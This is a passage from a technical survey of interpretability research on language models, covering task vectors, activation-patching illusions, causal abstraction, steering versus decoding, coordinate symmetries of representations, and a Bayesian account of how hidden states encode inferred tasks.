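Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a real model, using sentences like "Ann and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Ann". They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it has the desired effect. The direction it found in one feed-forward layer appeared to encode the position of the names, although earlier work had concluded that the layer contributed almost nothing to this task. They also showed that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple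 edit to the weights, which may explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that do not seem to store it.

The result could also mean that the layer contains two genuine representations of the names' position whose effects normally cancel, and that patching separates them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle, but find it implausible because their analysis predicts such directions in almost every feed-forward layer between two communicating components. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied to the illusion argument in 2024, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) lists their reply among the counterarguments to such criticisms.

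Researchers usually insert task vectors into the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely. They found a direction there that also encoded the names' position, and confirmed its role with further experiments. The method of insertion also matters. Hendel and colleagues overwrote a hidden state with a complete state that the model itself had produced on a different prompt. Adding a vector, especially after scaling it up, can create hidden states that no ordinary prompt produces. Such interventions need controls, and Yan and colleagues include some.

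### When the map is too flexible

One response is to use causal abstraction, which tests whether a model follows a whole algorithm rather than whether one vector has one effect. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory as a common language for interpretability research, which should avoid "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings. Roughly, a network implements an algorithm if its hidden states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that matching interventions on the two produce matching behavior. An algorithm for the "Ann and Ben" sentences might have one variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. Swapping the corresponding part of the hidden state between two prompts should then change the predicted name in the same way as swapping the variable's value in the algorithm.

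Researchers usually require the map to be linear, but the theory does not. Sutter and colleagues proved that without this restriction any algorithm fits any network, under five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Every layer preserves all information about the input.
- Every layer has hidden states that lead to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm can be matched to the order of the layers.
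- The network gives the right answers on the task.

Different inputs always have different hidden states, so a sufficiently complicated map can in effect identify the input from its hidden state and assign it whatever value the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including models that could not do the task. They tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences of the "Ann and Ben" type. With a flexible nonlinear map, the algorithm's predictions perfectly matched the outputs in untrained models of every size, whose weights were random. These models had learned nothing, so the map must have supplied the algorithm. With linear maps, the match was close to perfect only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and during training it followed that model's accuracy more closely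 than the match with nonlinear maps did. But even a linear map sometimes did better than the model, which suggests that it too can learn part of the task.

When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map no longer worked. Testing on new material can therefore expose a map that has only memorized its training examples. The theorem does not rule out such maps, because it concerns whether a map exists, not whether it can be learned from limited data.

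Adding one fixed vector for each task leaves little room for this kind of overfitting, but the risk grows when researchers replace the vector with something more flexible to capture harder tasks. If any function of the hidden state could count as the model's encoding of a task, even a model with random weights could qualify as encoding it. Requiring the function to be linear avoids this, but assumes part of what researchers want to find out. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between allowing any function and requiring a linear one.

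### Steerable but not decodable

Besides steering, researchers can check whether they can decode the relevant information from the hidden state. Nadaf compared steering with decoding on 12 tasks in six models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each task had eight templates, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". Testing the vector from each template on the other seven gave 4,032 directed pairs across all tasks and models.

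Nadaf decoded answers with the logit lens, the last-layer conversion into token scores that Hendel and colleagues had tried on their task vectors. Nadaf applied it to hidden states from prompts without examples or steering, and counted an answer as decodable if its first token was among the ten highest-scoring tokens. The threshold for successful decoding was 10% of questions at the best layer, and for steering it was 10% accuracy at the best layer and strength.

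Nadaf found that 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model were steerable but not decodable and only three were decodable but not steerable, although the paper had expected to find the second kind. This contrast depends heavily on the scoring. Nadaf defines successful steering by average accuracy over the eight templates, but the published counts use the best template, and the average accuracies in the same paper lead to a different result.

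| Outcome | Best template | Average over templates |
|---|---|---|
| Steerable and decodable | 58 | 53 |
| Steerable, not decodable | 10 | 9 |
| Decodable, not steerable | 3 | 8 |
| Neither | 1 | 2 |

With averages, the two kinds of mismatch are about equally common. The 10% threshold is also very low. Nadaf tested steering on 50 questions per template, so five correct answers were enough to meet it, and searching over layers and strengths makes it easier to reach five by luck. Small differences near the threshold can also change a classification. For example, decoding the first letter of a word counts as a success in Gemma's base version, at 10.5%, but as a failure in its instruction-tuned version, at 8.1%.

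Nadaf's main example is country capitals in Llama's base version, where the best template reached 88% with steering, while the logit lens reached only 5.6% on unsteered runs. But this model rarely names the capital without steering (8% accuracy on the bare prompts), so the low logit lens score is hardly surprising. Nadaf also tried the logit lens on steered runs, where it still reached no more than 7.8%. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own prediction for the next token. Steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the short output, so the steered answers probably came later in the text or began with a different token from the one Nadaf checked.

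In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, by contrast, steering made answers much easier to decode. For object colors, logit-lens accuracy rose from 1.2% to 91.8%. Nadaf suggests that steering writes the answer into the hidden state in Mistral but redirects later computation in Llama and Gemma. The difference in scoring makes this explanation hard to assess.

Nadaf also found that converting the vectors themselves into tokens gives mostly unrelated fragments, even when steering accuracy is above 90%, and concluded that the vectors encode instructions rather than answers. This is plausible, but the result is weak evidence for it, because one antonym vector must work for both "dark" and "hot", so we wouldn't expect it to point to "light".

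### Stronger decoders

The logit lens can miss information that is present in a different form, so Nadaf also tried a tuned lens, which rescales and shifts each number in the hidden state separately before converting the state into tokens. It made the answer decodable in only one of 14 cases (the main comparison had 10). But in the three-number example, this lens could not move information from the third number to the first, where the output layer could use it.

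Next, Nadaf trained a small neural network, called a nonlinear probe, to predict the answer from the hidden state, and tested it on new words. The control was an identical probe trained on randomly reassigned answers. A case counted as decodable if the real probe reached 10% accuracy and beat the control by at least five percentage points. Half of the original 10 cases met this standard. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, the probe recovered first letters 91% of the time, compared with 8% for the logit lens and 35% for the control.

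The five remaining cases do not show that the information is absent. Three of them concern the colors of objects, and the test could hardly have detected knowledge of colors even if it was there. Only about eight colors occurred as answers, so a list of ten guesses could include nearly all of them, and the control probe scored 88% to 99% without any real link between objects and colors.

A probe also does poorly when the answers to the test questions never appeared in its training. For capitals in Gemma's base version, the logit lens reached 93% while the supposedly more powerful probe reached 0%, probably because almost every country has a different capital. The same problem may explain the remaining synonym case. The only other case is first letters in Llama's base version, where the probe reached 33% and the control 31%.

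### What similarity predicts

Nadaf found that when vectors from two templates had a high cosine, they were not much better substitutes for each other. The task alone explained 40% to 59% of the variation in how well a vector worked on another template, and adding the cosine raised this by at most 1.1 percentage points. How well the vector worked on its own template was a better predictor, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93. The vectors for reversing the letters of a word had the most consistent directions across templates, yet they rarely worked. A consistent direction is not enough to show that a method has found a usable task vector.

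Even a large difference in steering accuracy between models may have little to do with their vectors. When the task was to name the category a thing belongs to, such as "animal" for "dog", steering accuracy averaged 8.5% in Llama's base version and 90.2% in Gemma's. But the same models scored 9% and 92% with five worked examples in the prompt. Llama apparently could not do the task in this setup, so it had little ability that a vector could restore.

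### Formation and use

A clearer statement of what each test measures would prevent some of these confusions. Lee and colleagues, whose survey requires any claim of linearity to specify the model, location, feature and data, also separate the formation of a representation from its use. Formation concerns how the input determines the hidden state. Let h(x) be the hidden state at a given location for input x, and y(x) the correct value of the feature. The model represents the feature linearly over a data distribution D if there are a matrix W and a vector b such that

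E[loss(W h(x) + b, y(x))] ≤ ε, averaged over x drawn from D.

The tolerance ε is how much error the researcher will accept. The model uses the representation if a specified intervention on the hidden state h(x) changes the output in the way a change in the feature should.

Under this definition, the failure of a logit lens does not refute linear representation, because the definition allows any W and b, whereas the logit lens uses only the conversion that the model applies at its last layer. A success shows only that the information is available at that layer, since later layers might not use it. Nadaf's threshold of 10% accuracy would also look less natural if a researcher had to state it as a tolerance of 90% error.

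The definition also shows a mismatch in the comparison of steering with decoding. Nadaf decoded answers, such as "light", but a task vector is supposed to encode the task, such as "give the opposite". A test of whether the model represents the task should set y(x) to the task that the prompt calls for. The clusters that Hendel and colleagues found are closer to such evidence. Steering with the vector then tests whether the model uses the representation.

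Lee and colleagues' test of use does not identify a unique vector. In the three-number example, adding either (1, 0, 0) or (1, 0, 5) would pass, so a definition of task vectors would need a further rule. A definition based on how the vector forms should choose (1, 0, 5), the shift that worked examples produce. A definition based on use could treat all vectors that differ only in the third number as the same task vector. It could instead choose the shortest of them, (1, 0, 0), although which one is shortest can change with the coordinates used to describe the model.

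## Which angles and distances belong to the model?

An angle or distance belongs to the model only if it stays the same when we change the network's internal numbers without changing what the network computes. In the residual stream of Llama-type models, cosines stay the same under the changes that the architecture allows, but absolute lengths do not. Inside attention heads, even cosines can change. Comparisons between separately trained models support even fewer geometric claims.

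### One function, two sets of angles

Suppose that two prompts produce the hidden states (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular, and that the next layer computes 3h₁ + h₂. The outputs are 4 and 2. Now double the first number in every hidden state and halve the weight that reads it, so that the next layer computes 1.5h₁ + h₂. The hidden states become (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the outputs are still 4 and 2. But the cosine is now

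(2 × 2 − 1 × 1) / (√5 × √5) = 0.6,

an angle of 53 degrees. Halving the first number instead, and doubling its weight, would give −0.6. No experiment on inputs and outputs can tell which of these networks has the "real" angle. In the previous section several vectors had the same effect in one fixed network, whereas here the network itself has several equivalent forms.

A geometric claim therefore needs a rule for when two representations count as the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, September 2026) argues that different versions of the linear representation hypothesis presuppose different rules, usually without stating them. The paper expresses each rule as a group, a set of reversible transformations that includes all their combinations. Each transformation maps a representation h to h′ = Ah + t, where A is an invertible matrix and t is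 a fixed vector.

| Group | Allowed A | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Affine | Any invertible matrix | Straight lines, dimensions of subspaces, whether one subspace contains another |
| Similarity | sQ, a rotation or reflection Q with a scale factor s | All of the above, plus angles and ratios of distances |
| Isometry | Q alone | All of the above, plus distances |

Doubling one coordinate of every hidden state is an affine change but not a similarity. Task vectors that lie in a plane through the origin still do so after any invertible A, but perpendicular task vectors are guaranteed to stay perpendicular only under a similarity. The translation t can change the angle between two hidden states measured from zero, but not the angle between two differences of hidden states.

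### Probes and steering vectors are different objects

A linear probe is a list of weights w that reads a concept from a hidden state h through the weighted sum w·h. A steering vector v is added to the hidden state to change it. Both are lists of the same length, so researchers often compare them by cosine or use one in place of the other. But if an invertible matrix A changes h to Ah, the steering vector becomes Av, while the probe must become A^(−⊤)w (the inverse transpose of A times w) to give the same readings.

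If v and w are both (1, 1), their cosine is 1. The doubling in the first example changes v to (2, 1) and w to (0.5, 1), which lowers their cosine to 0.8. The product w·v is 2 in both cases. It does not depend on the coordinates because it measures how much adding v changes the probe's output.

Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, no rule for converting probes into steering vectors is consistent under every invertible linear change of coordinates, except the useless one that sends every probe to zero. A useful conversion needs an inner product. If we allow similarities, which include uniform rescaling, the inner product determines the steering vector's direction but not its length, because doubling every hidden state doubles a steering vector and halves a probe. A researcher who adds a probe's weights to the hidden state has therefore assumed an inner product, perhaps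 without noticing.

### Four things to specify

Yao and colleagues propose that every claim about a representation should come with four things:

- G, the group of changes that count as mere redescription
- M, the space of objects the claim is about, such as displacements, directions, probes or subspaces
- F, the procedure that produces the object from the hidden states
- P, the predicate, which is the property that the researcher claims the object has

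Changing coordinates by any element of the group and then applying the procedure F must give the same object as applying F and then changing coordinates. Whether P is true must not depend on the coordinates. The group must include every change of coordinates that the model's architecture allows.

In-context vectors show why F needs its own entry. They are defined as either the average of a set of differences or the principal direction of those differences. Averaging commutes with any invertible linear change of coordinates, but stretching an axis can change which direction has the most variance. The principal direction therefore needs a fixed geometry even before anyone measures an angle.

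A claim about one geometric object can also rest on evidence about another. Yao and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Arditi and colleagues computed one vector for refusal, the behavior of declining a request. They added it to hidden states at its original length, and separately removed its direction from them. Both interventions worked, and they reported the results as evidence for a single refusal direction. This is a fairly mild case, since a displacement always determines a direction. But the first intervention depends on the vector's length and the second does not, so they do not test quite the same thing.

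Researchers could always satisfy the first two conditions by choosing a tiny group or making a very weak claim. Yao and colleagues therefore measure a claim's strength by the largest group under which it holds.

### What the architecture leaves free

An attention head compares a query vector q, computed from the current token, with a key vector k, computed from each token it can attend to. The score q·k determines how much attention that token receives. The head computes q and k with the weight matrices W_Q and W_K. Replacing them with

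W_Q → ΛW_Q and W_K → Λ^(−⊤)W_K

leaves every score unchanged for any invertible matrix Λ. Queries and keys can thus stretch in opposite ways without affecting the model's output, and cosines between two keys are not properties of the function that the model computes.

Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of numbers in q and k by an angle that depends on the token's position. This reduces the freedom, since Λ can now only rotate and scale each pair separately. Yao and colleagues show that this is still enough to change the cosines. Their practical example is KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosine similarity. Two equivalent settings of the weights could lead it to discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues do not dispute that KeyDiff works, and they offer a distance that avoids the problem:

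d(k₁, k₂)² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀ E[qqᵀ] (k₁ − k₂).

This is the average squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other. Stretching the keys leaves this average unchanged if the queries undergo the inverse stretch.

The change to W_Q and W_K does not affect the residual stream, where researchers usually insert task vectors, but the stream has symmetries of its own. Llama-type models divide each hidden state by its root-mean-square size before a layer reads it, then multiply each number by a learned factor, which we can absorb into the layer's weights. Suppose we replace every hidden state h with sQh, where Q is a rotation and s is a positive number. The division removes s, so each layer reads a rotated version of its old input. We can then restore the original computation, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, by rotating the weights that read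 from the stream and rotating and scaling those that write to it.

A general matrix A is not a symmetry of the whole stream, because it stretches some hidden states more than others and normalization then divides by the wrong factor. A fixed translation fails for a similar reason. The symmetries are therefore rotations, reflections and uniform scalings, all of which preserve cosines. Some designs allow fewer rotations, such as those that use the same matrix for input and output tokens.

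GPT-J and Pythia use an older form of normalization that first subtracts the average of a hidden state's entries from each entry. Adding the same constant to every entry therefore doesn't affect later layers, but it does change the cosines between hidden states. For example, (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2) are perpendicular, but adding 1 to every entry gives (2, 0, 1) and (2, 2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.45. Researchers should subtract each vector's average from its entries before comparing angles in these models.

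Passing these tests is necessary but not sufficient for a cosine to be a property of the function. The symmetries hold for every setting of the weights, but a particular model may allow other changes that preserve its function. For example, if its later layers don't use one direction of the residual stream, we could change what the earlier layers write there and alter the cosines without affecting any output.

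### Objections to the proposal

Yao and colleagues accept that their proposal narrows some conclusions. They argue that researchers aren't free to avoid this by counting only isometries as redescriptions, which would make every length and angle meaningful, when the architecture allows other changes, as it does for queries and keys.

A more serious objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, so the angles in those weights are facts about the model people use. Yao and colleagues agree, but say these facts describe the weights and the training procedure rather than the function. A researcher should show that they recur across random seeds and training runs before generalizing from them. They might recur, because weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favors some equivalent sets of weights over others. Training could therefore produce similar cosines between keys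 each time, even though the architecture does not require it.

Stating the group turns a vague dispute about the results of researchers such as Park, Choe and Veitch into a precise question about which inner product makes the concepts perpendicular and why we should use it. This is the reply to another objection, that the proposal only relabels assumptions those researchers already state.

### Deriving an inner product from word meanings

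Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) tried to determine which angles and distances belong to the model. They consider only its last step, which gives each token y the score λ(x)·γ(y), where λ(x) is the final hidden state for the text x and γ(y) is the token's output vector. The probabilities stay the same if we replace γ with Aγ + β and λ with A^(−⊤)λ, for any invertible A and any fixed vector β. Since training depends only on the probabilities, it does not select an inner product. Rewriting a Llama-type network allows only some of these replacements. Park and colleagues allow all of them because they treat λ as an arbitrary function of the text, and so cover any network that yields the same probabilities.

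Their solution uses meaning. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently, as language and gender do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A causal inner product is one that makes the directions of all such pairs of concepts perpendicular. To find one, Park and colleagues assume that when someone draws a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept carries no information about its value on a separable one. This leads to the formula

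⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the vocabulary. Using this inner product amounts to whitening, a transformation that gives the output vectors equal variance in every direction and no correlation between directions. It removes the problem in the first example: doubling one coordinate multiplies its variance by four, and the inverse covariance cancels the effect.

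The formula also involves a choice. An inner product in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 + d free parameters, and the perpendicularity conditions fix only d(d − 1)/2 of them. Park and colleagues set the remaining d parameters to one and acknowledge that they have no principle for doing so.

A causal inner product unifies the different interpretations of the linear representation hypothesis by providing the extra structure needed to convert between probe and steering directions. For gender, the difference γ("queen") − γ("king") acts as a probe, and the difference between the hidden states for "She is the" and "He is the" acts as a steering vector. Park and colleagues prove that, given enough separable concepts, multiplying the probe direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹ yields the steering direction.

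"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B and found that most pairs of causally separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. Adding the gender vector raised the score of "queen" relative to "king" but did not change the score of "King" relative to "king". The choice of inner product makes a large practical difference in some models. The ordinary inner product also worked fairly well in LLaMA-2, which surprised the researchers, but it did not work well in Gemma-2B, where the causal one still did.

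The formula depends on the output vectors, which interact directly only with the final hidden state. A task vector usually enters the model at a middle layer, where there is no equivalent of γ. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) write in a follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, that their technique "only works for the final layer representation", and they call the geometry of internal layers an open question.

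### Is everything perpendicular anyway?

In the follow-up, Park and colleagues predicted that the vector for a broad concept is perpendicular to the difference between a narrower concept's vector and its own. For example, "animal" should be perpendicular to "mammal" − "animal". They tested this on hundreds of noun and verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, and found cosines close to zero in Gemma-2B.

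Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that such results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions the standard deviation is about 0.016, so nearly all random pairs are within three degrees of perpendicular. Whitening pushes real vectors toward this state by removing the correlations between directions. For their earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, they ran the original code on lists of emotions and on categories of unrelated words. "Joy" appeared to be perpendicular to "sadness", and the nonsense categories behaved much like the animal ones.

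Kiho Park, the first author of both papers, replied that the emotion plot had not used a vector for joy. When Park estimated one from the critics' word lists, its cosine with sadness was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and the difference sadness − joy was 0.68. Park also conceded that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and described new ones.

The first baseline replaced each parent concept with a random one, and the cosines moved far from zero. This answers the simplest version of the criticism. If p and c are perpendicular vectors of equal length, the cosine between p and c − p is −0.71, not 0, so high dimension alone would not produce cosines near zero in this test.

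A better explanation for a trivial result is that the narrower category's words also belong to the broader one. Suppose all word vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and a parent category contains three words while its child contains one of them. If we represent each category by its average, then p = (e₁ + e₂ + e₃)/3 and c = e₁, so p·c and p·p are both 1/3 and p·(c − p) = 0. This holds whatever the words mean, even if they are "dog", "sandwich" and "running". When Park and colleagues shuffled the output vectors among the words, the cosines stayed near zero although the categories no longer meant anything. They then estimated each category's vector from a separate random 70% of its words, which moved the shuffled cosines to around −0.2 but left the real ones close to zero. In Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, −0.2 is about nine standard deviations from what random directions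 would give, so this is reasonable evidence that meaning contributes to the pattern.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) obtained the same near-perpendicular pattern from a theoretical model based only on which words occur together. The pattern may therefore reflect statistics of the training text rather than a mechanism for handling hierarchies. The pattern also may not extend to other concepts. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) applied a similar estimator to mathematical concepts in two reasoning models. The cosines were −0.67 to −0.68 for true parents and −0.70 for random ones, almost what unrelated vectors would produce. This limits how far the 2024 result generalizes but doesn't refute it, because the test used vectors for whole texts instead of output vectors for words.

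Park, Choe and Veitch have since moved away from a single inner product. With a fourth researcher, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, measure the distance between two final hidden states by how much their predictions differ. For a small change Δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions is approximately

½ Δᵀ Cov[γ | λ] Δ,

where the covariance now weights each token by its current probability. This distance does not depend on the coordinates either, but the geometry varies from one context to another. Park and colleagues describe adding a probe directly to a hidden state as a "type mismatch". Their alternative, dual steering, takes small steps that satisfy Cov[γ | λ] Δ = εβ, where β is the probe and ε the step size. In Gemma-3-4B, it turned "maintain" into "maintains" while ordinary addition shifted probability to unrelated words such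 as "to". The method again covers only the last layer.

### Separately trained models

Two models with different random seeds have no common coordinates, even if their hidden states have the same length. Roeder, Metz and Kingma showed in 2020 that their final hidden states can still match up to a linear change. The core of the argument is short. If two models give identical probabilities, then for every text x and every pair of tokens y and y₀,

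λ(x)·(γ(y) − γ(y₀)) = λ′(x)·(γ′(y) − γ′(y₀)).

Suppose d tokens have linearly independent differences from y₀ in both models, and let these differences be the columns of matrices L and L′. Then Lᵀλ(x) = L′ᵀλ′(x), so λ(x) = Aλ′(x) with the same invertible matrix A for every text x. Straight lines in one model are therefore straight in the other, but angles can differ. For example, weekdays that form a circle in one model could form an ellipse in the other.

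The argument assumes that the models have the same dimension d and that their output vectors are diverse enough to provide the d directions. In 2024, Marconato and colleagues dropped the diversity requirement and obtained a weaker equivalence that holds only on certain subspaces. They also proved that, under suitable conditions, several linear properties hold either in all models with the same output distribution or in none. One such property is that the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest".

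Both theorems require identical probabilities on every text, which separately trained models never achieve. Close probabilities are not enough, because a large difference between hidden states barely changes the scores if it lies in a direction where the output vectors hardly vary. The theorems also cover only the final hidden state, since two networks can reach the same prediction through different middle layers.

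### Which statements about task vectors survive?

The table applies these tests to common statements about task vectors in the residual stream of a Llama-type model.

| Statement | Does it survive a change of coordinates? |
|---|---|
| Adding the vector raises accuracy on the task | Yes, any invertible change, provided that the vector changes too |
| A flat boundary separates the hidden states of two tasks | Yes, any invertible change |
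| The task vectors span k dimensions | Yes if k is exact; if k counts the directions that explain most of the variance, only rotation and uniform scaling |
| Two task vectors have a cosine of 0.9 | Only rotation and uniform scaling |
| Vectors for the same task are closer together than vectors for different tasks | Only rotation and uniform scaling |
| A task vector has a length of 5 | No, but its length relative to the hidden state survives rotation and uniform scaling |

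A statement that stays true under rotation and uniform scaling, but not under other changes of coordinates, is a legitimate claim about a single model of this kind. Examples include claims about the clusters that Hendel and colleagues found and the cosines that Opiełka and colleagues measured. Researchers can also compare the pattern of cosines in one model with the pattern in another, but they cannot directly compare the two models' antonym vectors.

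Cosines also need a baseline. Chance cannot explain the cosine of 0.90 that Opiełka and colleagues found within a question type. Vectors for different question types were nearly perpendicular, which is harder to interpret because unrelated vectors would be too. In the 8,192 dimensions of Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of 0.011, so a cosine of 0.1 would be strong evidence of a shared component. But hidden states do not spread evenly over all dimensions. Venkatesh and Kurapath counted only about 60 directions of appreciable variation in a smaller Llama model. With 60 effective dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.13, and chance could easily produce a cosine of 0.1. Vectors from prompts with shuffled answers would be a more realistic baseline than random directions. The same caution applies to claims that new tasks occupy a nearly perpendicular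 subspace.

The choice of origin can also produce angles. Researchers often subtract the average over all tasks to remove what the vectors have in common. If k task vectors are perpendicular and equally long, subtracting their average gives every pair a cosine of −1/(k − 1). With 18 tasks this is a negligible −0.06, but with two tasks it is −1, which makes two unrelated tasks look like exact opposites. The angle between centered task vectors therefore depends on the whole set of tasks, so a definition would have to include that set in the procedure.

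In a plain residual stream, each layer adds its output to the state it receives, so any rotation of the coordinates must be the same at every depth. The cosine between a vector from layer 12 and one from layer 20 is therefore as well defined as a cosine within one layer. Yao and colleagues warn that directions from two layers may follow different transformation rules even if they have the same number of dimensions, but in a plain residual stream their rotations cannot differ. A high cosine would still not show that the two vectors do the same thing, because different layers process them.

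## Can a task vector be defined from the process that generates the data?

A task vector can be defined from the process that generates the data if we know which tasks generated it. Yan and colleagues define the vector for a task as the model's average hidden state on long sequences from that task, minus its average over all tasks. Such a vector exists for almost any model, including one that ignores the task, so the definition is informative only with the four properties that accompany it. Together, these properties describe the hidden state as a mixture of task vectors, each weighted by the probability of its task given the text so far.

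### Inferring a hidden task

Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. Coin A lands heads with probability 0.8 and coin B with probability 0.2. A model sees only the results and has to predict the next one. The choice of coin is a latent variable, meaning that it determines the distribution of the sequence but never appears in it. Yan and colleagues treat a task as a latent variable of this kind.

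At the start, each coin has a probability of 0.5. Every head multiplies the odds on coin A by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and every tail divides them by 4. After heads, heads, tails, the odds are 4 to 1, so the posterior (the probabilities after seeing the evidence) is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The chance that the next toss is heads is then

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

With K tasks, let z be the task, s_t the token at position t, and α_k(t) the posterior probability of task k after t tokens. If the next token depends only on the task and the current token, the best prediction is

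P(next token) = Σ α_k(t) P(next token | z = k, s_t), summed over the tasks k.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposed that language models make this kind of inference from worked examples. It assumes that every training document has a latent concept, such as the usual order of facts in a short biography (name, nationality, occupation). A model has to infer the concept to predict the next word well. It can then infer the concept from a prompt like "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", which updates its posterior without changing its weights.

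One difficulty is that prompts do not look like training documents. A biography rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the jump is misleading evidence about the concept. Xie and colleagues treat each concept as a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states and emits tokens as it goes. They prove that the model's most likely answer becomes optimal as the number of examples grows if, for every wrong concept θ,

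Σ KL_j(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim, summed over the token positions j of one example.

The left side is the average evidence an example provides for the correct concept θ* over θ. The right side bounds the misleading evidence from the jumps between examples. Longer examples therefore help, even when the extra tokens are in the question rather than the answer.

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on about ten million tokens of artificial text from five concepts. The networks learned from examples in their prompts, but a transformer trained on a single concept did not, and neither did one trained on random transitions. The theory describes the distribution of the text, not the network, so it cannot explain why networks that predict text about equally well differ in how well they learn from examples. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, transformers with 12 and 16 layers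 had validation losses of 1.42 and 1.43, and accuracies of 85% and 89% with 64 examples. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a similar loss of 1.44 but an accuracy of 96%.

### Beliefs as positions

The Bayesian account describes what a model should predict, but leaves open how its hidden states represent the posterior. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, offered an answer for hidden Markov models. Let η be a row of probabilities, one for each state of the process. When an ideal observer sees token x, the probabilities change to

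η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**).

Entry (i, j) of the matrix T(x) is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries, and dividing by that total makes the new probabilities sum to one. The coin example is a special case with two states and no movement between them. T(heads) has 0.8 and 0.2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the formula turns (0.5, 0.5) into (0.8, 0.2) after one head.

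With three states, each list of probabilities is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. The general shape is called a simplex, which is a line segment for two states and a tetrahedron for four. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a three-state process for which the ideal observer's beliefs form a fractal pattern inside the triangle. They used linear regression to predict these beliefs from the 64 numbers of the final residual stream, and the predictions formed the fractal. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the center.

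In another process, every third token depends on the two random tokens before it, and several of the 36 possible beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next token. The researchers could recover these beliefs only by combining the hidden states of all layers. Distances between the recovered beliefs closely matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The transformer had therefore kept information useful only for predicting later tokens. A definition based on a single layer could miss some of this information.

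Regression from hidden states to beliefs shows that the beliefs can be recovered from the hidden states, but not what else the hidden states contain. Yan and colleagues make a stronger claim in the opposite direction, and try to reconstruct the hidden state from the posterior.

### The definition

Fix one layer, and let h_t be the hidden state at position t and μ_t its average over all training sequences. Yan and colleagues assume that, given the task, the next token depends only on the current token. This is the Markov property, and they extend the framework to data in which the next token depends on a fixed number of recent tokens. Strings of nested brackets have no such limit, and there the framework breaks down. When the property holds, a model that has identified the task needs to know only the task and the current token. We can therefore split the hidden state into a part that these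 two determine and a residual ε_t:

h_t = E[h_t | z, s_t] + ε_t.

The vector for task k is

θ_k = lim (E[h_t | z = k] − μ_t) as t → ∞,

whenever this limit exists. The formula has the same form as many of the extraction methods described earlier, but here the training process, and not the researcher, supplies the two distributions: sequences from task k and the whole training mixture. The accuracy that the vector produces plays no part in the choice.

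The definition uses long sequences because short ones leave the task uncertain, and averaging over uncertain states would mix the tasks. The four properties describe both long and short sequences.

| Property | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| P0, stability | In long contexts, the task and the current token determine the hidden state | E‖ε_t‖² → 0 |
| P1, separation | In long contexts, the task and the token make separate contributions that add up | E‖h_t − (μ_t + θ_z + ν(s_t))‖² → 0 |
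| P2, interpolation | In shorter contexts, the task part is a weighted average of task vectors | h_t ≈ μ_t + Σ β_k(t) θ_k + ν(s_t), with β_k(t) ≥ 0 and Σ β_k(t) = 1 |
| P3, posterior alignment | The weights are the posterior probabilities | β_k(t) ≈ α_k(t) |

Here ν(s_t) is a vector for the current token, the same in every task.

Suppose the task vectors are u for coin A and −u for coin B. If P3 holds exactly, the task part of the hidden state after the sequence heads, heads, tails is 0.8u + 0.2(−u) = 0.6u. The full state also contains the overall average and the vector for tails.

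| Tosses | Posterior for coin A | Predicted chance of heads | Task part of the state | Log-odds on coin A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| H | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.60u | 1.39 |
| HH | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.88u | 2.77 |
| HHT | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.60u | 1.39 |
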